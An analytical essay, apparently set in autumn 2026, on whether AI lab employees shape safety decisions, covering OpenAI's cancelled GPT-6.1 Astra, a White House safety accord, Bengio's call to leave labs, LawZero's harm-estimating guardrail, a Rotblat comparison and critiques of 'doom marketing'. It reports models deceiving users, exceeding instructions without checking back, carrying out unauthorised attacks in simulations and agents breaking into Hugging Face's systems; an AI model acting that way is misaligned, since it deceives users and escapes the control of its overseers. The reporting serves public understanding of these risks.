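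### GPT-6.1 Astra

Staff can more plausibly claim credit for OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what people asked of it without checking back. The news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

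Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision. She had signed the July letter, but her team's ordinary work was what mattered here. Employees tested the model and found a problem, and the company acted on the result, as people hope will happen when they take a safety job.

The executives had other reasons to cancel. Another incident so soon after the July break-in could have damaged OpenAI more than a missed launch. Nolan reports that US officials had already made the company delay the full release of an earlier model, so it could not count on being free to launch this one. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product.

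An earlier warning helps separate these explanations. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. *The New York Times* revealed the exchange on 29 September in an article that The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said no additional security measures followed.

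Staff raised safety concerns both before and after the break-in, but in these two cases executives acted only afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because a failed test is harder to dismiss than an email. Still, it suggests that employees' knowledge was not enough to change a launch schedule until an accident had shown how serious the consequences of ignoring them could be.

The decision also did little to slow OpenAI. The company kept the same underlying model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market throughout, although Jackson notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

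### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that frontier developers agreed to establish. A company monitors what its models can do, whether they are aligned and whether they are breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

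The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

There is little evidence that the employees' letter produced the accord. The employees had asked for an international effort to control the pace of automated research, but the accord covers checks inside American companies and sets no limit on pace. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres the day it was signed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The commitment on hacking closely matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, and Basu presents the whole accord as Washington's response to such failures. The companies also had a commercial reason to sign, since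 promising to police themselves might delay stricter rules.

### What researchers say they won

By October some researchers were challenging their employers more directly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite scientists who criticised company strategy in public and whose support was needed for any deal with the government or a rival to work. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

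The cancelled donation is the clearest sign of staff influence in 2026, because researchers objected to that specific payment and Brockman then decided not to make it. But he may have been responding to voters, who were growing more hostile to AI a few weeks before the midterm elections.

Most of the evidence about the two bills comes from employees who wanted OpenAI to support them. A company spokesperson said OpenAI's positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to regard some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. The researchers' version gets some support from a critic close to the Trump administration, who complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI, though this critic may have found it convenient to blame them for Altman's choices.

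### Why staff win more on procedure than on speed

Nearly all the changes that staff can plausibly claim to have won since July are procedural or political, such as support for outside audits. Such changes can matter a good deal, because an auditor may find a problem that justifies a halt. OpenAI's pauses in training did slow it down, but they followed accidents. None of the companies gave up on superintelligence or on automating AI research.

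A simple calculation suggests why. Let L be what a company would lose if its dissatisfied researchers left, p the probability its managers assign to their leaving, and C the cost of giving them what they want. Managers who care only about the company's competitive position will give way if

p × L > C.

If L is 100 and p is 10%, the managers will agree to anything that costs less than 10, so they will accept an audit committee that costs 2 but refuse a six-month halt that costs 60. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave at once, so p was far higher and they could win a much larger concession. The signatories of the July letter were, in effect, trying to reduce C. If every developer halts together, none falls far behind, and the cost to each might drop from 60 to 8. The same researchers could then win a halt without making a stronger threat.

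L is large for the best researchers because so few people can do their work, as Meta's offers in 2025 showed. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep them. Researchers also know about problems that outsiders cannot see. Journalists take them seriously when they speak up, partly because doing so can damage their careers and the value of their shares. A company that ignores them therefore risks losing their labour and harming its reputation.

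Those shares also make leaving expensive and give staff a reason to want the company to grow. Confidentiality rules limit what employees can reveal. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed the letter, which suggests that many worried about speaking openly. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October must have added to that worry. Most staff are also much easier to replace than the scientists Curi describes, and a recruit's chance of steering a company depends partly on whether its managers would notice if she left.

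AI may weaken even the best researchers' position. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing the large majority of new code in the company's own software. If AI took over half of what the dissatisfied researchers do, L in the example would fall to 50, and the most they could win would fall from 10 to 5. They could then no longer win even the joint halt, at a cost of 8. Mowshowitz urged employees to organise soon because he expects them to lose leverage over time. Automating AI research, which the signatories wanted time to prepare for, would also make their employers need them less.

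## Yoshua Bengio's call to leave and Joseph Rotblat's departure from the bomb project

On 8 October 2026, while some researchers were pressing their employers from inside, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He had taught some of the people he was addressing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1944 while helping to build the atomic bomb, and he left the project. Both men believed the stakes were enormous but did not think this was enough to justify taking part.

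### Bengio's letter

Bengio (2026) opens *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

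Bengio's confession makes his letter harder to dismiss as a lecture, but the people he is writing to may not be making his mistake, which was to think the danger was distant. Evan Hubinger stays at Anthropic although he thinks the danger may be less than ten years away. If Hubinger is deceiving himself, it is more likely about how much good his work does.

Bengio concedes that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He says he isn't judging them, and asks them only to consider honestly whether they are willing to help with work that could end in disaster for everyone. But later he tells anyone who truly prioritises safety that it is time to go.

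Bengio still calls for leaving because, he argues, the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, as it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. OpenAI's record that autumn partly supports this. Its safety tests stopped one model in September, but it was selling a successor by November. However, many safety researchers never expected to slow the race. Someone who studies how to detect deception in models may hope only to make the outcome less dangerous.

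Bengio then turns to two reasons the companies give for hurrying. They say that China must not reach recursive self-improvement before the United States, and each American company believes it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects both reasons, arguing that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. If every builder would lose control of the system, it hardly matters who finishes first. But a company whose AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, though also unprepared, is still better than one whose AI carries a 20% risk.

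The argument about China also concerns power, because a government could use a perfectly obedient AI to crush its opponents. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio said that people were probably more likely to use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than to lose control of it. He would like a coalition of countries, democracies at first, to develop advanced AI together, share the benefits and promise never to use it to dominate others. No such coalition exists, so someone who fears a Chinese lead this year will find little in the letter to change their mind.

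Bengio appeals to AI companies' staff because he expects neither executives nor governments to act soon enough, even though the companies ask governments to regulate. In his September speech at the UN Security Council, he complained that developers admit their products could be catastrophic, offer no convincing technical solution, and say they are locked in a race. Altman told the same meeting that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio repeats the line in his letter and adds that the chief executives don't act as if they believe it. He also quotes Jacob Coxon on the near-resignation of colleagues who keep their heads down and try to make their own work safe.

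### LawZero

Bengio also offers them somewhere else to work. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is developing what he calls Scientist AI. Today's models learn first by imitating what people write and then by producing answers that people reward. Bengio thinks both stages give the models goals nobody intended. A model that imitates people may pick up their wish to survive, and one that earns rewards for pleasing people may learn to deceive them.

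Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and would give some indication of how far to trust the estimate. Its developers would label the training data so that the model can distinguish established facts, such as proofs and measurements, from records of what somebody said. If thousands of web pages say the Earth is flat, the model has to explain why people wrote that, and it is more likely that they were mistaken than that the Earth is flat. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the model to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

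LawZero would first use the system to supervise other companies' AI agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate

P(harm | proposed action, context)

and block the action if the figure was above a set limit. Because the system would have no goals of its own, it should have no reason to hide a danger. Later, Bengio hopes to build agents from the same predictor by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely. He says his mathematics makes it extremely unlikely that such an AI would do harm of its own accord, provided its training meets certain conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover people who use the AI to do harm.

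LawZero started with US$30 million and had raised just over US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), according to LawZero (2026). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero has said it became a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Two governments are now by far its largest known funders, and Canada's AI minister wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms". LawZero therefore still faces pressure from governments, though it is probably gentler than the pressure of a share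 price.

Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, LawZero, which he says lacks time and people. LawZero has no shareholders. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, The Logic reports asking its managers about the money Scientist AI might make. One said they would open champagne if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought theirs. But founders have reasons besides money to believe in their projects, and Bengio has just described how love of his work once misled him. His advice to leave doesn't depend on LawZero, because a researcher who agrees with him about the companies but has doubts about Scientist AI could join the evaluator METR, as Joe Benton did.

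A more serious problem is that LawZero may be too late. Its government funding is about 0.25% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering, and training a Scientist AI at frontier scale would cost billions. For now, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also doubted that Scientist AI could be more capable than its rivals, as Bengio hopes, because if it could, the companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to what they already had.

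As for the lack of time, Bengio said he could not sit and watch while there was even a 1% chance that everyone would die. He sees no better path, and thinks it foolish to rely entirely on patching systems that nobody trusts. This is a good case for funding LawZero, but it doesn't show that a particular alignment researcher would do more good there than at a company where she can work on the most advanced models.

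Bengio's complaint about the companies' safety work could also apply to his own. A reliable guardrail would make commercial agents safer to sell, and so make the next model easier to release. He could reply that the guardrail would at least accurately show when a model was unfit for release, which he doesn't believe companies' current monitors do.

### Whether departures leave the careless in charge

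In *Against SURA*, published on 31 October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued against the kind of advice Bengio had given. He coined the acronym, from "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that people, companies and countries worried about AI must stop work on it whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he wants the world to be ready for Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment most seriously pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts. With a six-month lead, they would have six months to do alignment research on AI close to superintelligence. The plan requires careful companies to be ahead, to have good alignment teams, and to stop at the right time. All three become less likely if their most worried employees resign.

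The July letter gives a rough idea of who might follow Bengio's call to leave. If everyone who signed it left, Anthropic would lose about five times as large a share of its staff as Google DeepMind would, and xAI would lose almost nobody. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of these companies has reason to worry about that, though Bengio would be less worried because he thinks none of them is ready.

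Halberstadt (2026) applies a similar worry to individual jobs in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, arguing that if a worried person refuses an alignment job, somebody just as talented who doesn't care about extinction will take it. A commenter replied that if the replacement is just as good, the worried person is free to do something else useful, which is also the result of the replaceability calculation for Carlsmith's case. The commenter also doubted the premise, because some of these posts stay empty or go to noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt then clarified that the replacement may be equally able but will work on what the employer wants, such as releasing the current model, instead of research that might still hold for superintelligence. He told people who already have a more useful job in AI safety to keep it.

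A little algebra shows what Alexander and his critics disagree about. Let a be the chance of a global pause, s the chance that things go well with one, and c the chance that they go well without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is

a × s + (1 − a) × c.

Suppose a is 10% and s is 90%, and a wave of resignations raises a to 11%. If c is 60%, the resignations do net harm once they lower c by more than about 0.34 percentage points. If c is only 10%, they can lower it by up to about 0.9 points, nearly a tenth of its value, before doing net harm. People who expect Plan C to fail therefore have much less to lose by urging everyone to leave.

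Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that a pause may well not happen and that much of the hope then lies in Plan C. But he doubts that resignations lower c at all, since people who quit and raise the alarm may also frighten the remaining companies into taking more care. On balance, he expects a reasonable number of departures to help both plans. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Plan C itself. He thinks it is in practice the same as openly nationalist racing, because in both cases people decide they are the good guys and should therefore build dangerous AI first.

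People at the companies had answered much of this before Bengio wrote. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks had agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept their jobs. Nolan noted that earlier resignations with similar warnings had not drawn such public support from key staff who remained. Others had stayed and asked for government help through the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, commented that pacing works "only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. Bengio wants international agreements too, but he doesn't think employees should keep building while they wait for them.

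### Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible. He said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he tried to put the idea out of his mind because making weapons was no job for a scientist, but he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. Germany's invasion of Poland persuaded him to work on it. By then he was at the University of Liverpool, where he helped show by experiment that a bomb was feasible.

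Rotblat worked on the bomb as a deterrent, because he thought that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Rotblat never intended the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany. In his 1985 essay, quoted by Miller (2005) in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, he writes that he "convinced" himself of the deterrence argument. By then he considered it folly, because Hitler would probably have ordered London's destruction from his bunker whatever the consequences for Germany.

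Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, early in 1944. The enormous industrial effort there convinced him almost at once that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb during the war. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked but stayed, because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In November James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists there, told him that according to intelligence reports Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat immediately asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* describes him as the only wartime Los Alamos scientist who left for moral reasons.

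In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat asks why others who had also joined because of Germany did not leave when he did. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations were right, and they wanted to put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were still a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

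The essay makes Rotblat's departure look simpler than it was. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances far more complicated, though no less noble. Rotblat's superior, Chadwick, saw "very obvious advantages" for British physics in having him back at Liverpool, where he was needed to rebuild the department. Rotblat also knew more about cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, than anyone else in England.

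Rotblat's departure did nothing to stop the bomb, and he could not use it to warn anyone. Security officers had compiled a dossier that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He disproved it easily, but they still made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who had been too ill to leave Warsaw with him in 1939 and did not survive the war. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him. Colleagues who had stayed on the bomb project joined him at Pugwash, so he probably could have done that work without leaving early.

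### A condition for leaving

Rotblat worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. When that began to look impossible, he adjusted his reason and stayed in case Germany found a shortcut. But his reason could still turn out to be false, and when it did, he stopped. His colleagues replaced it with other reasons, such as saving lives in the war with Japan, which may have been a good reason but wasn't why they had joined.

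Halberstadt advises anyone who joins a frontier developer to set "red lines" publicly before starting, so that friends can hold them to account. This protects against gradually accepting more risk. Suppose an employee accepts each new model as long as it is no more than 10% riskier than the last. After seven models, she could have accepted nearly twice the original risk, although no single step seemed large. If she had set her limit at 50% above the original risk, she would have left at the fifth model.

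A similar condition for AI would name a fact that removes one of the reasons for working at the company:

| Reason for being there | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Others will build it anyway | The main rivals accept limits that outsiders can check |
| This company is more careful | It drops the commitments that set it apart, or releases a model its own safety staff judged unsafe |
| Safety research can succeed in time | Its methods fail on stronger models and the company trains the next one regardless |
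| My work makes a difference | Managers ignore the results, or the job turns into making models more capable |

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Germany had given up on a bomb long before Rotblat heard about it, and an employee of one AI company may know just as little about whether a rival would honour a limit. She can see her own employer's behaviour much more clearly. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, any employee who had chosen that promise as a red line would have had to act or explain why it no longer mattered. Explaining can be legitimate, because a condition written years earlier may turn out to be about the wrong thing. But people are less likely to change their reasons without noticing if they have written down the first one. Carlsmith has prepared financially to leave Anthropic but has published no such condition for leaving,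 and Amodei has published none for stopping the company's work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Rotblat left because Germany was no longer competing to build the bomb. By his reasoning in 1944, a working German project would have been a reason to stay, and AI companies see new models from their rivals every few weeks. Bengio is asking people to leave while the race is still on, which is harder. Rotblat later rejected deterrence, which brings him closer to Bengio, but in 1985 he admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

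The bomb was a secret wartime state project with one employer and one purpose. Once Germany was no longer a competitor, Rotblat had no reason left to build it. AI companies sell products that people find useful and hope to cure diseases, so they would still have reasons to continue if China stopped developing AI. Their staff can also move to a competitor, an evaluator or a nonprofit, and can usually explain in public why they left, as Coxon did to an audience of millions. A resignation can therefore achieve more now than in 1944. Having AI first also offers less protection than having the bomb first, because a badly aligned AI might endanger its own makers, while a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it.

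In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic weapons under international control. Bengio says it failed because neither side would be first to leave the race. Much of the dispute was about the order of steps, since the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs gone first. That fits Bengio's account, but it also suggests that goodwill would not have been enough without a way to check compliance.

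Alexander defends staying by analogy to nuclear weapons. He would welcome a disarmament treaty but doesn't think any country should give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quotes this in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and instead imagines a country racing to build enough weapons to threaten human extinction, so that it can seize power before another country does the same. He thinks a third country that stopped one of them should not then reward the other. Pace's example suits a company that is still building something its rivals would fear, rather than one that already has it, as in Alexander's.

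AI developers have also compared themselves to the people who built the bomb. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in his 2015 email to Musk. In 2019 he told a *New York Times* reporter that the original project had the level of ambition OpenAI aspired to, and he paraphrased its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, as believing that technology happens because it is possible. The *Times* reported in 2023 that some of Anthropic's staff compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers, weighing moral choices about a powerful technology. The Manhattan Project is also a warning that work can continue after the reason for it has lapsed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic test, but the work at Los Alamos went on.

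## The charge that talk of large stakes serves the companies

A developer that compares its work to the atomic bomb is warning the public, but also telling investors and customers how powerful its product is. When Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, critics on the left and the right replied that the danger he described served Anthropic's interests.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, published one of the more careful replies five days later. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, which he won't say of Altman or Musk. He also agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and Amodei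 was not worried enough to delay.

The sale went ahead in November, but it is weak evidence of whether Amodei is sincere. If a careful company has to be at the frontier to do any good, it needs a great deal of money to stay there, so he would have sold the shares either way.

Karpf has a better argument about the evaluators Amodei wants to embed in AI companies. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and failed to expose the fraud that ruined both companies. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic engineers at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. Joe Benton moved in the opposite direction,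 from Anthropic to METR, though his move also supports Karpf's complaint that AI safety is a very small world.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed letting the government block dangerous models. These proposals answer the point about legal force, but Karpf also objects to companies shaping the rules they will live under. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he instead proposes holding companies liable when their products hack websites and strictly enforcing the penalties. He expects companies would then slow down on their own to avoid being "fined out of existence".

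Liability should work well for harms a company can pay for. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the most its shareholders can expect to lose is $15 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent the damage.

Other critics accuse the companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous, distracting people from present harms, inviting rules that shut out rivals, and misjudging how fast AI will change the world. Critics often make these accusations together, but each needs different evidence, and the last could be true even if the companies are sincere.

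### Danger as advertising

The columnist Brian Merchant calls the practice "doom marketing". Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, summarises his argument that executives exaggerate what AI can do, for good and ill, to draw investment and impress corporate and government customers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They think people who promise that AI will save the world have much in common with people who warn that it will end it, since both describe a machine of immense and inevitable power. Bender and Hanna think no such machine exists, and that "AI" is mostly a marketing term for several kinds of automation. Trent (2026) writes more bluntly in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic's marketing department "is called 'existential risk'".

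If the charge is right, developers should sound more alarmed when they want money or attention than they do in private, and their warnings should often prove exaggerated. There is some evidence for the charge. Fear of AI did attract early investors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who put money into DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in case people misused it, and newspapers around the world reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

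Tallinn, however, invested because he shared the fear, not because the company's warnings persuaded him that he would profit. Anthropic's later backers could look at its sales. According to Karpf, the company was telling investors in 2026 about a possible $30 trillion market, which is an appeal to the benefits.

The private emails between Altman and Musk also count against the charge, because they date from 2015, before the two had anything to sell. In February of that year, Altman had already written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, while he worked at Google, and Shane Legg's warning dates from 2011.

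The common defense that the companies' founders were worried before there was any money in it is only partly true. DeepMind already had investors in 2011, and Altman's fears helped OpenAI attract $1 billion in pledges. The founders' early statements show that the fear was probably real when it began, but not that it would have lasted as long if it had started to cost them money.

By the autumn of 2026, talk of large stakes was beginning to hurt AI companies politically. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that even lawmakers and officials who favour AI wished its leaders would stop talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and a poll found that most Americans thought AI was bad for society. This is some evidence that the warnings were not planned as publicity. Still, a warning that frightens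 voters may impress a company choosing which model to buy, and nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's growth came from its warnings and how much from its models.

Critics also apply the charge to the July attack on Hugging Face. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that journalists repeated what amounted to advertising. In his account, OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server rather than really cheating or hacking. He is right that the public should hear about the missing restrictions. But an accident that makes OpenAI look careless is poor advertising, and an agent may need considerable skill to break into a computer system even when nobody has tried hard to stop it.

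### Distant catastrophe and present harm

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In comments published by the institute, she says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on what its technology does now, including ordinary chatbot errors. People have used Claude for fraud and malware, and to steal data from the Mexican government. She thinks the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and dropped it when it no longer helped.

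The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres examine why people wanted human-level AI in the first place. In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the goal to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers evade responsibility for systems that hurt marginalised people and concentrate power. They also argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can say what tests would show that a machine meant to do everything is safe. They would rather see researchers build systems for defined tasks.

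Their engineering argument is strong whether or not the history is right, and many people at Anthropic would accept its premise. The history is less useful for judging the danger, because people can have bad reasons for wanting a machine that turns out to be dangerous. In *AI as Social Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that today's debates about AI grew out of 1990s science fiction, but that history has the same limitation. The worry is also older than that. Alan Turing told an audience around 1951 that people should expect thinking machines eventually to take control, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design better machines.

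The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is causal, so it can be tested. If it is true, such talk should leave people caring less about those harms, or legislators doing less about them. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy conversation in September 2026, as he thinks they have about once a year since 2023. He is probably right about that month, because attention in any one month is limited.

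Over longer periods, though, the evidence suggests that talk of existential risk doesn't distract people from immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured what ordinary people thought shortly after reading, so they don't rule out distraction among officials. But in the autumn of 2025 California passed both a law on catastrophic risk and a law on companion chatbots, which suggests that at least one legislature could deal with both.

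A narrower version of the charge holds up better. Language that draws attention away from a company's decisions is useful to its lawyers, even if every technical statement in it is accurate. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the agents that attacked Hugging Face "rogue", because an investigator who concentrates on the model's behaviour may neglect how managers designed the test and what they decided beforehand, and so help the company's defence. Barrett similarly criticises chief executives who talk like passive witnesses to a danger they are creating.

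Talk of large stakes has not so far kept investigators away. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general. The Senate inquiry covers both the hacking and the existential risk of OpenAI's products, so talk of extinction may have helped bring the company's present conduct under scrutiny. The July attack also makes present and future harm harder to separate, because it had already happened and was the kind of event that people worried about superintelligence had been predicting.

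### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to regulate it for the industry's benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is how regulation usually works. David Sacks is the most prominent person to accuse AI developers of regulatory capture. He is a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs Trump's council on science and technology.

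In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that, since they were the frontier, they could slow down if they wanted to and should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replacing product liability with an approval process. Sacks also questioned METR's independence. Karpf, who disagrees with the administration about almost everything else here, shared his doubts about METR and his preference for liability. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation, but not a version that Anthropic and OpenAI have written.

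Sacks explained the mechanism after Amodei's November essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million spends half.

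That is a good argument against applying such a law to everyone, and the remedy is a threshold. If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin, the smallest company it covers pays 4% and the start-up pays nothing. Sacks's fear would come true if legislators set the threshold too low or treated each customised copy of a large model as a new one. A threshold also has a drawback, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

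The cartel argument is harder to answer. Each developer spends billions on training partly because its rivals do. If they all agreed to train less, each could save money without falling behind, and customers would get worse models at higher prices. An agreement made purely for safety might look the same from outside, except in details such as whether new competitors can join on equal terms and whether the limits loosen once safeguards improve. Amodei's proposed waiting period would hold back whichever developer is ahead, which in November was often Anthropic.

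The lobbying record is more complicated than Sacks's account. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI law. OpenAI was asking for regulation in public while resisting the rules closest to being passed. This is good evidence against taking its calls for regulation at face value. But the company was trying to avoid a burden, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would accept one because it fell more heavily on rivals.

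Another test of the theory came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though they should have welcomed it if such rules protected large companies. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed the milder Senate Bill 53, which became law and applies to Anthropic, but mostly requires it to do things it was already doing.

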